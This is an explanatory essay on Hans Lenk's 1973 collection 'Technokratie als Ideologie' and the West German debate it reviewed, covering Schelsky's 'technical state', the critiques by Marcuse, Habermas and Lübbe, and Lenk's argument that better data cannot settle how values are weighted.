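# Hans Lenk's "Technokratie als Ideologie" (1973) and the West German Technocracy Debate

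## What did Helmut Schelsky mean by the "technical state"?

*Technokratie als Ideologie* ("Technocracy as Ideology") is a collection of essays edited by the Karlsruhe philosopher Hans Lenk in 1973. It reviews a West German debate about whether people were losing control of political decisions to technology. The debate's main point of reference was a 1961 lecture by the sociologist Helmut Schelsky (1912–1984). Schelsky described a state in which not even experts govern, so readers who don't know the lecture can easily misread "technocracy" in the title as government by experts.

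### Two meanings of technocracy

The philosopher Hermann Lübbe complained in Lenk's volume that "technocracy" refers at best to a bundle of problems, so listeners cannot know which one the speaker means. Haring (2010), in *Herrschaft der Experten oder Herrschaft des Sachzwangs?* ("Rule of experts or rule of technical necessity?"), quotes this complaint and distinguishes two meanings. The first is a form of rule, more clearly called "expertocracy", in which scientifically trained specialists make the decisions and their knowledge justifies their power. The second is a condition in which decisions follow from the supposed requirements of technology and it hardly matters who holds office. August (2021), in *Technologisches Regieren* ("Technological Governing"), a history of ideas about steering societies, makes nearly the same distinction between the rule of technicians and the rule of technique.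 He adds that writers in the debate often announced one thesis and then quietly undermined it with the other.

Expertocracy is the much older idea. The French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825) argued that if France suddenly lost its ruling elite, people would grieve but there would be no political harm, whereas the loss of its scientists, engineers, economists and craftsmen would take at least a generation to repair. He therefore wanted industrialists to run the administration with the help of councils of specialists. The American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929) criticised industrialists because owners and their managers held back output to protect profits. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he proposed that a "soviet of technicians" run production instead. A technocracy movement formed around Veblen and Howard Scott in the United States in the 1920s and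 1930s. August writes that by the post-war years the movement no longer mattered and "technocracy" had become almost purely a term of abuse.

These programmes replace the people in command, but some people still give orders and others obey. Schelsky's early work stayed close to that way of thinking. In *Berechtigung und Anmassung in der Manager-Herrschaft* ("Justification and presumption in the rule of managers"), Schelsky (1950) examined the American writer James Burnham, who had forecast in *The Managerial Revolution* that managers in firms and public offices would come to rule in place of owners and politicians. Schelsky thought Burnham had captured three convictions of the time: that capitalism was dying without the promised socialism having arrived, that the state was increasingly intervening in the economy, and that bureaucracy had given power to former subordinates. He noted that only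 the last supports the concept of the manager. In 1961 he returned to Burnham's book and described a state with no ruling group.

### The lecture of 15 March 1961

Schelsky gave the lecture "Der Mensch in der wissenschaftlichen Zivilisation" ("The Human Being in Scientific Civilisation") to a research association of North Rhine-Westphalia, which published it in its series the same year, together with a *Diskussion* (1961). He discussed the state mainly as an illustration. Haring points out that his real subject was the position of human beings in an industrial world. Schäfers (1987), in *Schelskys Theorie des technischen Staates*, still put the effects of technology on people's minds and motives first among the things the theory helps researchers notice.

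The idea of a technical state suited the climate of those years, when faith in planning was common across the political camps, according to an essay in *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* (2011). In West Germany, though, its best-known theorists were the conservatives Hans Freyer, Arnold Gehlen, Ernst Forsthoff and Schelsky himself. August also points to the arrival of cybernetics, the new science of control and communication, which prompted people to ask in print whether a governing machine might one day make politicians unnecessary.

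Schelsky started from the idea of his teacher Gehlen that the human being is a creature of deficiencies, poorly equipped by nature, that makes tools to stand in for the organs it lacks. Schelsky thought this no longer described modern technique. He used "technique" to mean a procedure more than a stock of machines. The procedure breaks an object or an action down into elements that do not occur separately in nature, then recombines them for the greatest possible effect. An assembly line, for example, divides a craft into motions that no craftsman ever performed on their own and rearranges them for output, whereas a hammer just lengthens the arm.

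This procedure does not depend on metal or machinery, so it spreads. Schelsky drew here on the French writer Jacques Ellul, whom he quoted at length, as August notes. Ellul had added two groups of techniques to those of production: techniques of organisation, which reshape firms, administrations and the state, and "human techniques" such as medicine, psychology and education, which work on people directly. Schelsky adopted this broad sense of "technique". In his account, technique reaches into every cobbler's workshop and farmyard, and its standard, efficiency, becomes a general measure of human action.

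Schelsky's next step gave the debate its central concept, *Sachzwang*, or technical necessity, meaning a constraint that seems to follow from the facts of a technical situation and to leave only one reasonable course. The word dates from the 1920s, and in the key passages Schelsky prefers *Sachgesetzlichkeit*, a lawfulness in the things themselves. He argued that every technical success immediately becomes a social and psychological problem too. People face a constraint of their own making, which places demands on how they live and permits only another technical answer. Mass motoring, for example, brings congestion and accidents. These call for traffic engineering and safety training, which make more motoring possible. Schelsky called this circle the inner law of scientific civilisation.

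Schelsky concluded that a society cannot plan its future by fixing a purpose and then looking for the means, even though technocracy is usually associated with planning. An engineer may still be able to handle a single problem this way, but a society's next problems will come out of techniques nobody has yet invented. The means determine the ends, and in Schelsky's wording technical possibilities compel their own use. This is a strong form of what later writers call the technological imperative, the idea that people will build whatever they can, or ought to.

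So far the argument yields pressure to act, and to act technically, but it does not determine a single course of action. For that, Schelsky needed to assume that there is what he called, in English, a "scientifically best one way". On this assumption, as knowledge improves, the solutions to a problem converge on the one with the highest attainable performance. Everything he went on to say about politics depends on this. Suppose that two designs for a power supply were both technically sound, but one was cheaper and the other safer. Someone would have to decide how much safety is worth, and further measurement of the two designs would not settle the question. Lenk later attacked this assumption.

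If this assumption holds, every advance in knowledge leaves less room for political decision. The statesman becomes an analyst, designer, planner and executor, and the expert eventually replaces him, but has no decisions of will to make either. Schelsky believed he could already see this beginning, with political decisions dwindling while the state's responsibilities kept growing. Ellul had argued that these two trends are connected. The state has to coordinate the ever larger technical systems of a modern economy, so it extends into one area of life after another, but each extension binds it more tightly to what those systems need and leaves it less to decide.

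Schelsky argued that the relation between rulers and ruled eventually dissolves. Greven (1987), in *"Technischer Staat" als Ideologie und Utopie* ("The 'technical state' as ideology and utopia"), regards this claim as the real provocation of the lecture, more than anything Schelsky said about machines. The power of people over people gives way to technical necessities, which no parliament can enact or repeal and which cannot be understood as expressions of a creed. In his best-known sentence, Schelsky says that nobody "rules" any longer; an apparatus is running and must be operated properly. He accordingly redefined sovereignty as belonging to whoever commands the most effective scientific and technical means in use in a society.

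Schelsky wrote that the technical state drains democracy of its substance "without being anti-democratic". In his account, the government administers technical necessities, parliament checks that it does so competently, and the people become an object of the state's techniques. Old forms of rule can remain as empty husks. Politics in the ordinary sense survives only to compensate for the system's imperfections, which in practice means managing citizens' motives so that they accept measures already decided on other grounds. The technical state needs no justification, since technique rules because it works and for as long as it works optimally.

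Schelsky made a similar argument about the individual. Education in the old German sense promised a person some intellectual and moral independence from the pressures of practical life. He thought the sciences could no longer provide that independence and that the universities had long since become training schools for techniques. August suspects that the German debate focused on Schelsky more than on anyone else because he addressed the independence of both the citizen and the state.

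### A state without rulers, made by people

Schelsky did not call this technocracy because, according to Haring, the ending "-cracy" implies a ruler and Schelsky's model has none. Its experts are operators with no programme or will of their own to impose, and other equally competent experts would do the same things. This separates Schelsky sharply from Veblen, whose engineers were to take power and use it. Later writers called his model technocracy anyway, which is one reason the word came to cover two such different ideas.

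It is harder to say whether Schelsky thought technology had become independent of people, and his interpreters disagree. According to August, he adopted Ellul's view that techniques have become autonomous. Haring calls talk of the "rule of an autonomous technology" misleading, because Schelsky insisted that technology is people's own work and that when they submit to it, they submit to constraints they made themselves. The long passage that Greven quotes supports Haring, because in it Schelsky describes a lawfulness that human beings themselves produce "as science and work".

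Much of the disagreement goes away once the origin of technology is separated from how it operates. August observes that "autonomous" had two meanings in the debate. The weaker was that artefacts, once people have shaped them, impose a particular order on those who live with them. The much stronger one was that technology creates for itself the social surroundings it requires. Writers tended to use the weaker meaning when they explained how the technical world arose and the stronger when they described how it works now. Schelsky fits this pattern. In his account, people made the constraints but cannot unmake them, because every attempt to deal with a constraint takes the form of more technique. Haring's own paraphrase describes human beings as powerless before constraints largely detached from them. So the denial is sincere but has little effect on the argument. It would matter a great deal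 if Schelsky had asked which people produced a given constraint and whether others could have produced a different one.

### Why experts disagree

Experts contradict each other, which is an obvious difficulty for the idea of one best way. Schelsky knew this and called such disputes *Gutachterkämpfe*, battles of expert opinions. Governments were commissioning more and more scientific reports, and the reports recommended different things. He thought this happened because science had not yet matured. As long as it cannot identify the best solution, specialists will propose several, and politicians keep a limited freedom to choose among them. He expected better science to settle these disagreements. He placed the West Germany of his day at this intermediate stage, which he called the "state of interest groups". It was a forerunner of the technical state, and organised interests still influenced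 its policy. He thought the public already preferred the experts' factual proposals to the parties' world-views.

The explanation fits some cases well, since specialists do stop arguing over questions that measurement can settle. But it also makes the thesis very hard to test, because agreement among experts counts as evidence for it, while disagreement is taken to mean only that they have not agreed yet. Schelsky needed a way to distinguish disputes that more research will end from disputes that persist because people want different things or weigh the same risks differently. His account has no place for the second kind. Greven makes a similar but broader criticism, that Schelsky exempted his basic premise from any empirical check, although he otherwise cared a great deal about empirical grounding.

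### Description, prediction and evaluation

Schelsky presented the technical state as a "model", and Haring reads it as an ideal type, a deliberately purified picture that extends present tendencies to their end. The argument therefore mixes descriptions with predictions. Schelsky plausibly observes that modern technique works by analysis and recombination, that it has moved from workshops into administration and psychology, and that the use of expert reports is growing. The circle of problems and solutions is only partly descriptive. It is easy to find inventions that caused social trouble, but these examples don't show that only a technical answer is ever available, which Schelsky states as a law. He also predicts that science will converge on one best way, and his predictions that personal rule will end and democracy will be hollowed out depend on that convergence.

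The wording of the lecture blurs these differences. In the passage Greven quotes, Schelsky uses the present tense: democracy "loses" its substance and technical necessity "takes the place" of the people's will. He also speaks of the structures of "a coming age". A reader could take him to be describing the Federal Republic in 1961 or predicting what would succeed it, and critics read him both ways.

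Haferkamp (1987), in *Technischer Staat und neue soziale Kontrolle* ("Technical state and new social control"), tried to get round this by stripping the theory, together with a related one of Jürgen Habermas's, down to six claims about trends:

- Political rule increasingly takes its bearings from science.
- Technical knowledge of how to rule exists, and rulers use it.
- Only this knowledge still defines the aims, grounds, means and side effects of action.
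- The ruled put up with technical rule.
- Disturbances decline, and a "quiet society" results.
- Appeals to interest or ideology become rare exceptions.

A sociologist can look for each of Haferkamp's trends. The list leaves out the "one best way", understandably, because that idea concerns a limit that science approaches, and no observed trend could establish that the limit exists. But the tendency becomes a necessity only if there is one best way. Even without it, all of Haferkamp's trends could hold in a country where politicians had chosen to listen to scientists and could choose to stop.

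Schelsky goes beyond description when he discusses the state of interest groups. He faulted it, arguing that organised interests obstruct the common good, while experts advance it through factual solutions. Haring objects that this is no longer analysis, because bargaining among interests may be perfectly rational by political standards, and Schelsky judged it by the standard of efficiency, whose spread he claimed only to record. Elsewhere he seems less approving of the technical state. He wrote of a "reconstruction" and reshaping of the human being, which hardly sounds like praise, but then treated the general lament for "the human" as a phantom pain of mechanisation. Haferkamp thinks Schelsky already felt the prospect as a threat in 1961. August reports that some contemporaries instead suspected Schelsky, a pupil of Freyer and Gehlen, of wanting the authoritarian state back and using technical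 necessity to ask for it in terms that sounded free of ideology.

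## How did Schelsky's critics answer him before 1973?

Schelsky's critics on the left had a practical reason to answer him. If technical necessity determined what governments do, people who campaigned for more say in universities, firms or the state were asking for control over something nobody controls. Greven attributes the debate mainly to a young generation of left-wing social scientists, among them Claus Offe, Wolf-Dieter Narr, Frieder Naschold and Dieter Senghaas, who found West Germany's political and social order rigid and backward-looking. They turned a question about the nature of the modern state into one about how far people could democratise the Federal Republic. Claus Koch and Senghaas collected part of the discussion in *Texte zur Technokratiediskussion* ("Texts on the technocracy discussion") in 1970. The best-known critics accepted much of Schelsky's description but disputed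 what followed from it.

### When is a constraint purely factual?

In an essay that Koch and Senghaas included in their collection, the political scientist Martin Greiffenhagen attacked the idea of technical necessity. According to Haring, he argued that people can recognise a decision as purely factual only within a "homogeneous social space", where they already share the relevant values. If engineers tell a town that it has to widen a road because traffic will otherwise come to a standstill, this is a constraint only for residents who agree that traffic must flow. Those who would rather have fewer cars can take the same forecast as a reason to leave the road alone. Greiffenhagen thought modern societies could hardly produce the agreement on values that the appeal to necessity requires.

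Schelsky could have answered that if efficiency was becoming everyone's standard, as he claimed, people would acquire the missing common values by living with technology. Once most people drive, for example, they want wide roads. This argument is partly right, and it may explain why some constraints go unquestioned for decades. But even if everyone values efficiency, a hospital director must still choose whether to aim for the longest lives or the least pain.

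### Marcuse: domination as technology

Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979) came close to Schelsky's view, though he stood on the opposite political side. He belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of social theorists who drew on Marx, and had emigrated to the United States. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he described an industrial society so comfortable that protest dies away and people can no longer picture a different one. He wrote that technique itself is domination over nature and people, rejecting the usual view that technology is a neutral tool rulers may use well or badly. In his view, the purposes of those in power shape the construction of the technical apparatus from the start. He also thought that modern scientists had framed their concepts to make nature controllable, and that this attitude had carried over to human beings.

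In *Het begrip technocratie* ("The concept of technocracy"), van Steenbergen (1971) was struck by Marcuse's similarity to Schelsky, but noted that Marcuse was openly critical of a development that the conservative Schelsky accepted with resignation. Marcuse and Schelsky both thought that personal command was giving way to the maintenance of an apparatus. Unlike Schelsky, Marcuse thought that domination continued and had become harder to recognise, because people who submit to it seem only to be adapting to equipment that makes life easier.

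If domination lies in technology itself, a change of government or ownership won't end it. Marcuse therefore thought that a free society would need a new science, whose practitioners would form different concepts of nature and even establish different facts. It is hard to say what such a science would look like, but Van Steenbergen tried the idea out on the mass media. The writer Hans Magnus Enzensberger had argued that radio need not carry messages in only one direction, since every transistor radio is built so that it could also transmit, and that the obstacle was political. Van Steenbergen replied that people were stuck for the time being with the one-way system they had, and that some techniques do compel a particular use. His claim that a free society would have to discard some of the technology it inherited is weaker than Marcuse's claim about science, and easier to defend.

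Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a younger member of the same school, rejected the strong claim. In *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"?* ("Technology and science as 'ideology'?"), Habermas (1968) relied on Schelsky's teacher Gehlen, who had observed that human beings transfer their bodily functions to technical means one after another, starting with the work of hands and legs, then energy production, then the senses, and finally the controlling functions of the brain. If technology develops along these lines, it is a project of the whole species, and no revolutionary class could replace it with a different one. People might learn to meet nature as a partner, but that attitude could not replace the work that machines do. Habermas also pointed out that Marcuse wavered, since elsewhere in his book Marcuse had written that a computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist government equally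 well, which makes technology neutral again.

Schelsky could have exploited this wavering. If domination lies in technology as such, no identifiable people exercise it, and "nobody rules" is a fair description. If it lies with the people who own and use the machines, technology is not to blame. Marcuse could have replied that particular designs favour the interests of those who commissioned them, but he would then have had to show this design by design. Agger (1976), in *Marcuse & Habermas on New Science*, instead defended Marcuse as the more faithful reader of Marx and thought that Habermas's rejection of a new science implied mere political reformism. Neither point bears on whether a new science is possible.

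### Technical and practical questions

Habermas wanted to keep Marcuse's suspicion that appeals to technology can hide power, without calling technology itself oppressive. He began by distinguishing two kinds of action. In *work*, or purposive-rational action, people pursue given goals under given conditions, either by following technical rules based on empirical knowledge or by working out which option best fits their preferences. In *interaction*, or communicative action, at least two people follow norms that they both understand and recognise, and that tell each what to expect of the other. Breaking a rule has different consequences in each. An engineer who ignores the laws of statics fails because her bridge falls down, but if she breaks a promise, other people hold it against her. A technical rule is valid if the statements behind it are true, whereas a norm holds only because people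 recognise it as binding.

From this Habermas derived the distinction that most weakens Schelsky's argument. Technical questions concern the best means to a given goal, while practical questions, in Habermas's sense, concern the norms of living together that people have good reason to accept. The "one best way" applies at most to technical questions, such as how a clinic can treat more patients in a day. Whether paying patients should go first is a practical question, and better data on clinics won't answer it.

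In an essay of the early 1960s, *Verwissenschaftlichte Politik und öffentliche Meinung* ("The scientisation of politics and public opinion"), Habermas distinguished three models of how experts and politicians work together. In the *decisionist* model, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, experts supply knowledge of the means and the politician chooses between competing values, a choice that no argument can finally justify. In the *technocratic* model, which is Schelsky's, expert knowledge determines the choice and the politician carries it out. Habermas preferred a *pragmatist* model, taken from the American philosopher John Dewey, in which experts and politicians keep talking to each other. People revise what they want as they learn what is technically possible, and their wants in turn guide the experts' research. The public has to take part because the values under discussion are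 its own.

Schelsky would probably have placed the pragmatist model in his interim "state of interest groups". He could also have pointed out that a discussion among millions may never end, while the waterworks have to keep running. Habermas himself thought that the conditions for such a discussion were largely missing. These points raise serious doubts about whether the model would work, but they don't show that agreement among experts about means would settle a question about norms.

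Oraldi (2023) later objected, in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, that Habermas's wording conflated technology with technical rationality. Andrew Feenberg had complained that Habermas thereby took technology out of politics. Oraldi thinks a distinction between "technology" and "technique" leaves room for political criticism within Habermas's position. That seems right, because although a way of reasoning about means may be politically neutral, the people who create a particular broadcasting network decide who can speak and who can only listen.

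### The learning machine

Habermas also described where he thought the habit of treating practical questions as technical would lead. Van Steenbergen sets out his four stages:

1. People use scientific techniques to reach goals that they have set according to their own values, and others can still criticise those values politically.
2. Planners use decision theory to choose between techniques as well, by the standard of economic efficiency.
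3. Planners calculate against an opponent who is calculating too, as in game theory. They reduce each side's values to a single one, survival and the avoidance of risk.
4. People hand the decision procedure over to machines that can learn, and these machines steer organisations and eventually a whole society.

In the first two stages, planners keep values out of scientific argument. From the third stage on, values return in a form that suits the method, and survival is the only aim left when nobody discusses any others. The fourth stage was still fiction, and Habermas called it a "bad utopia". He attacked its assumption that people gain control over their history by controlling more and more processes. A government could steer traffic, wages and even moods precisely without its citizens ever having settled how they wanted to live. By 1971 he saw the beginnings of this stage in the systems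 theory of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

Habermas gave this worry some concrete support in the 1968 essay. He went through a list of inventions that the futurist Herman Kahn expected within 33 years, and found many techniques for controlling behaviour among the first fifty, including new forms of surveillance and drugs to regulate mood. He added that he was not claiming a self-regulating society would come about, or was even feasible.

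Schelsky could have accepted most of this sequence, since his experts already behave much like the machine. But he would have denied that anything was lost in the process, because he thought the means determine the ends, so nobody could have chosen the goals beforehand. Habermas's first stage directly contradicts this. Their disagreement is partly a historical one about whether people once set goals for their techniques in a way that they no longer do.

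### The thesis as a background ideology

In 1968 Habermas thought the technocracy thesis mattered more for its effect on ordinary people than as a theory. He started from two changes that he dated to the last quarter of the nineteenth century. States began to intervene in capitalist economies to keep them stable, and research became so closely tied to production that science turned into the leading productive force. State intervention undermined the old justification of market society, that free exchange is fair to everyone, so governments offered a new one based on minimum welfare, secure jobs and stable incomes.

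This changed what politics did. Habermas quotes a 1968 conference paper in which Offe wrote that politics was degenerating into obedience to "avoidance imperatives". Officials watch for risks to economic stability and try to prevent them. These tasks are technical, so officials can do them without public discussion. Discussion might even be dangerous, because citizens could start asking why the economy is arranged so that the state has these tasks at all. The arrangement therefore requires most people to stay out of politics, and they need a reason to accept this.

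Habermas called the technocracy thesis a "background ideology" and cited Schelsky, Ellul and Gehlen for its scholarly versions. He insisted that social interests still determine the direction, functions and pace of technical progress. But these interests now coincided with an interest in keeping the whole system going, so nobody discussed the private control of capital or how the state distributed compensation. Since economic growth really did depend on science, scientific progress looked like an independent force to which politicians had to adapt. People who believed this could accept that elections only let them choose between rival teams of administrators.

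Habermas used "ideology" in a wider sense than usual. The word normally refers to beliefs that present an arrangement serving particular interests as neutral or unavoidable. Habermas meant that too, but he thought the technocratic belief also harmed the interest all people share in settling their norms by talking to each other. He called this belief "less ideological" than earlier ideologies because it did not merely create an illusion that people's interests were satisfied.

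Offe gave a more concrete account of where the constraints come from. In the passages that Habermas quotes, he argued that some interests prevail because a government that violates them seriously risks economic instability. Neglecting other needs carries no such risk, which is why modern factories and armies existed alongside stagnating transport, health care and schools. Bus passengers, for example, can't respond to a late bus with anything comparable to an investor's threat to move capital abroad over a tax. On this view the finance minister does face a constraint, as Schelsky said, which is why politicians feel they have no choice. But the constraint comes from the way property is organised, not from engineering, and a parliament could in principle change that.

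Schelsky could have replied that Habermas had nearly come round to his view. If the ruling interests no longer belong to an identifiable class, as Habermas and Offe both held, their account differs little from that of a state in which nobody rules. Schelsky could also have asked how a parliament would reorganise property without setting off the risks that Offe described. Haring supposes that he would have called deliberate limits on technology temporary, and gives Germany's restrictions on embryonic stem cell research as an example. The first reply is the strongest, but it overlooks that even if no group is in charge, some people gain from an arrangement and others lose, and they can argue about changing it.

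There was little evidence that the ideology worked. Habermas admitted in a note that he knew of no empirical studies of how widely people held it, and that one had to extrapolate from other surveys. He also wrote that nobody anywhere had even begun to put the technocratic programme into practice. He made a good case that the thesis could help to keep citizens quiet, but it was conjecture that it was doing so in West Germany in 1968.

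Habermas expected resistance to come from students and school pupils. Drawing on early American studies of activists, he described them as privileged young people who were not fighting for a larger share of money or leisure and who rejected the idea of being compensated in this way. His remedy was a second kind of rationalisation. Better technical systems give people more control, he argued, but institutions become more rational only when people can discuss their norms in public, without restrictions or domination. The argument appeared in English in *Toward a rational society* (1970), alongside essays on the protest movement and university reform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas* describes the movement's target as the authoritarian and technocratic structures of higher education and politics, so for readers in the movement, an answer to Schelsky was also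 an argument for university reform.

Habermas later became less pessimistic. In an obituary, Greve (2026) recalls that Habermas, who died on 14 March 2026, moved away from his early view that the public sphere had lost its political character, and returned to the subject in a 2022 book that also dealt with digital media. This weakens the 1968 argument, which links the background ideology to a depoliticised public. However, the distinction between technical and practical questions does not depend on how politically active the public is.

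## What is in the 1973 volume, and what did Lenk argue?

Habermas called the technocracy thesis a background ideology in 1968. Lenk also used the word "ideology" in the title of his 1973 book, but his complaint was more basic. He thought that people who attacked or defended "technocracy" were often talking about different things, and that Schelsky was wrong to believe in one best way.

### The book and its contributors

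Kohlhammer published Lenk's 238-page *Technokratie als Ideologie* in its philosophy series in 1973. The subtitle, "Sozialphilosophische Beiträge zu einem politischen Dilemma", means "Social-philosophical contributions to a political dilemma". Librarians filed the book under ideology, political sociology and "rule". Anyone without a copy has to reconstruct its arguments from writers who quote it and from Lenk's later summaries, which may be tidier than the original.

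Lenk, Lübbe and Jörg Berkemann (born 1937) certainly contributed to the volume. Lenk's essay, near the front, is titled "'Technokratie' als gesellschaftskritisches Klischee" ("'Technocracy' as a cliché of social criticism"). Lübbe's "Anmerkungen zur aktuellen Technokratiediskussion" ("Remarks on the current technocracy discussion") is on pages 94–104. Library catalogues name Berkemann as a contributor.

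Günter Ropohl, who later wrote a book with Lenk about engineers, may be a fourth contributor. Greven credits him with a shrewd survey, written in the early 1970s, of the whole debate. That date fits Lenk's volume, but Greven cites only a book that Ropohl published in 1985. Greven seems to be quoting Ropohl when he calls Schelsky's lecture a document of conservative intellect, as fascinating as it was dangerous. Haring counts the 1973 volume among the few works that try to cover every meaning of technocracy.

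### Lübbe on the people who speak for science

Lübbe complains on the first page of his essay that "technocracy" names only a bundle of problems. The complaint has practical consequences. If people call a central bank technocratic because nobody elected its economists, parliament can change how it appoints the directors. But changing the appointments would not help if people mean that the markets leave the bank no choice about interest rates.

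In a 1998 paper, Lübbe described technocracy as the idea of replacing politics with rule by technical necessity. He pointed out that the great champions of this idea were planners with strong moral and political convictions. Haring's history supports this. Saint-Simon denounced the idle as an "anti-national" party. Veblen's call for a council of technicians failed because the engineers' training had not given them any wish to govern.

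If Lübbe is right, people with a political programme rule, or try to, and cite science as their reason, but science itself does not become a ruling power. This is a good argument against the claim that expertocracy is an unpolitical form of government. It is weaker against Schelsky, because his technical state did not have or need advocates.

Lübbe was wary of the critics of technology too. He devoted a chapter of a 1994 book to the warning that people must not make everything they can, and in his subtitle he treated it as a kind of moralism.

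### One word for many claims

Lenk shared Lübbe's suspicion of the word and went about it more systematically. By 1971 he had distinguished nine partly overlapping uses of "technocracy" and "technocratic", as van Steenbergen reports. In the 1973 volume he catalogued twelve interpretations that he considered substantially different, according to Greven. Much later, in his encyclopedia entry *Technocracy*, whose bibliography reaches to 1999, he listed "at least seven":

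- Expertocracy, in which experts take decisions away from elected representatives. Lenk thought this was still the most popular meaning.
- Social engineering, in which administrative procedures gain power and individuals at most look after them. Lenk associated this with Ellul, and it is the closest of the seven to Schelsky's technical state.
- The technocracy of work, which the American engineer Frederick Taylor set out in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911).
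- The technological imperative, or "can implies ought", which Lenk attributed to Marcuse and to the science fiction writer Stanislaw Lem.
- Systems technocracy, in which administrators run society with the methods of systems engineering.
- Enforcement by design, in which the authorities build systems that make a law almost impossible to break. A ticket barrier is a simple example, since it stops passengers from travelling without paying and leaves little for an inspector to do.
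- The American technocracy movement around Howard Scott.

He considered four of these still viable: expertocracy, social engineering, the technological imperative and systems technocracy. He admitted that intellectuals had lost interest in the technological imperative since the 1960s. He did not include enforcement by design, which is a little surprising because he also warned about government by computer. Perhaps he regarded it as part of systems technocracy.

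Van Steenbergen objected that Lenk tended to list the meanings side by side, although they had developed out of one another. People first used the word for the rule of an identifiable group, such as engineers, then for politicians who relied on technical methods of forecasting and planning, then for the dominance of an apparatus, and most recently for the dream of a completely planned society. He was right that this order explains a good deal, for instance why almost nobody still proposed technocracy as a rational alternative to democracy. But Lenk's point still holds, because evidence for one meaning is not evidence for another. A ministry that hires more engineers may be moving towards expertocracy, but that doesn't show it has fewer choices. The number of meanings matters less, since it depends on how finely one divides them.

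Van Steenbergen did endorse another of Lenk's distinctions, between describing a technocratic trend, as Schelsky said he was doing, criticising a society for being technocratic, as Marcuse did, and proposing technocracy as a programme, as Veblen did. A description needs evidence that the trend exists. A critic also has to say what is bad about the trend, and someone proposing a programme has to show that it would work and that people should want it. Veblen's programme failed when the engineers ignored him, but this was not evidence about whether governments were coming to depend on engineers.

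### Why better data cannot choose the weights

Lenk's main objection to Schelsky is to the idea that there is "one best way" to solve a problem. In *Technocracy*, he recalls arguing in 1973 that political questions cannot be decided the way technical ones can, and says experience has largely confirmed this. Political decisions require choosing between values as well as gathering information, and a society, unlike a machine, has no single objective standard of performance. Lenk thought that many technical problems have no single best solution either. Greven cites the 1973 volume and Ropohl on this point, and adds that what seems the best technical solution is often only the most profitable one under existing conditions.

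Haring also criticizes Schelsky's idea of the "one best way", but on different grounds. She doubts that scientists could ever reach the complete knowledge it requires, because they work by trial and error and have to be ready to revise their results. Schelsky could have accepted this, since he only needed solutions to keep converging. Lenk's objection is more damaging because it would hold even if scientists knew everything about the options.

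In the earlier power supply example, engineers might score the cheaper and the safer design out of ten. The scores here are invented, and a higher cost score means a cheaper design.

| | Cost | Safety | Total if cost counts 70%, safety 30% | Total if cost counts 30%, safety 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Option B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

Option A wins with the first set of weights and option B with the second. The order changes when cost counts for five ninths of the total, or about 56%. Engineers can correct the scores, and this can change the result. If new tests raised A's safety score from 4 to 6, the threshold would fall to about 43%, and a town that gave cost and safety equal weight would switch from B to A. But the town could not use the tests to decide whether equal weight was right.

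Even adding up weighted scores is a choice. Residents who refuse to live near any plant scoring below 5 on safety would reject the original option A no matter how cheap it was.

As an economist might point out, weights are data too, because surveys can measure how much money people would give up for a safer plant. A council would be foolish to ignore such surveys, but people will want different things, and someone still has to decide whether to average their answers or give the plant's neighbours a larger say.

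This undermines Schelsky's view that experts disagree because science is still immature. In the example, two experts can agree on all four scores and still recommend different designs because one of them cares more about cost, so better measurement will not resolve their disagreement. Lenk observed that attempts to settle such questions scientifically often end in endless debates among rival experts, while the values at stake go unexamined.

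A council could guard against this by asking its experts to state their scores and their weights separately. More research may settle a disagreement about scores, but one about weights is for the council and the voters to decide. The separation is never perfect, since a safety score already depends on value judgements, such as how many minor injuries are as bad as one death.

Schelsky's account still works where one option is better on every criterion. A third design that scored 10 on both cost and safety would beat A and B whatever the weights, and experts who knew the scores would have no reason to disagree. Research can also eliminate an option by showing that it is worse than another in every respect. Many routine decisions are probably like this, which may partly explain why talk of technical necessity sounds so plausible. However, the result depends on which criteria are included. If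 the third design required flooding a valley, people who cared about the valley would add a criterion for it, and the weights would matter again.

### In what sense is technocracy an ideology?

The belief in one best way can easily serve as an ideology in the usual critical sense. An official who chooses the 70/30 weights and then announces only that option A "came out best" presents a choice as a finding, which benefits whoever wanted cheap power. Haring thinks politicians mostly appeal to technical necessity in this way, to justify a programme and hide the convictions behind it.

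Greven goes further and argues that the ideology works only on people who are shut out of decisions. Insiders know that things could be different, because they argue and bargain over them in small circles. Outsiders see only the result, which looks unalterable. If they do get involved, they run into other people's power rather than technical necessity. One of his examples from the 1980s is whether the nuclear reactor at Kalkar should go into operation. He may overstate how clearly insiders see their own choices, since an engineer who has used the same weights for thirty years can easily forget that they are a choice.

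Lenk seems to have criticized a wider group than Greven did. In the title of his essay, he put "technocracy" in quotation marks and called it a cliché of social criticism, so he was aiming at critics of technocracy as well as believers in it. A critic who blames "technocracy" for a motorway also fails to ask who decided to build it. Greven makes a related complaint about radical opponents of technology in the 1980s, who argued that some risks were too great for ordinary politics to handle. He thought they too were trying to exempt their convictions from political conflict.

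In *Technocracy*, Lenk agreed with the French-language writer Jean Meynaud, who had concluded in 1964 that technicians were not conspiring to seize power, although technical matters were becoming ever more important. On this view, technocracy can be an ideology even if nobody set out to deceive. Lenk returned to the connection between technocracy and ideology in a 1991 essay in English, "Ideology, Technocracy, and Knowledge Utilization".

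### Systems technocracy

Lenk called technocracy an ideology and also warned that it was a danger. These claims are compatible because a mistaken belief can change what people do. Officials who expect every problem to have an optimal solution will set up procedures that produce one, and once everyone relies on the procedure, they may all forget to ask about the weights.

Lenk warned of systems technocracy, the steering of society through systems engineering. Systems engineers treat traffic, energy supply or a whole economy as a set of connected parts, model the connections and adjust the parts to improve the whole. Lenk called the version that runs through computers "computerocracy". He traced the discussion back to the 1973 volume and to an earlier paperback, *Philosophie im technologischen Zeitalter* (1971) ("Philosophy in the technological age"). The idea was an important addition to the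 debate because elected politicians can introduce systems technocracy gradually, by adopting useful models, without a ruling class of engineers or a law that forces society along one path.

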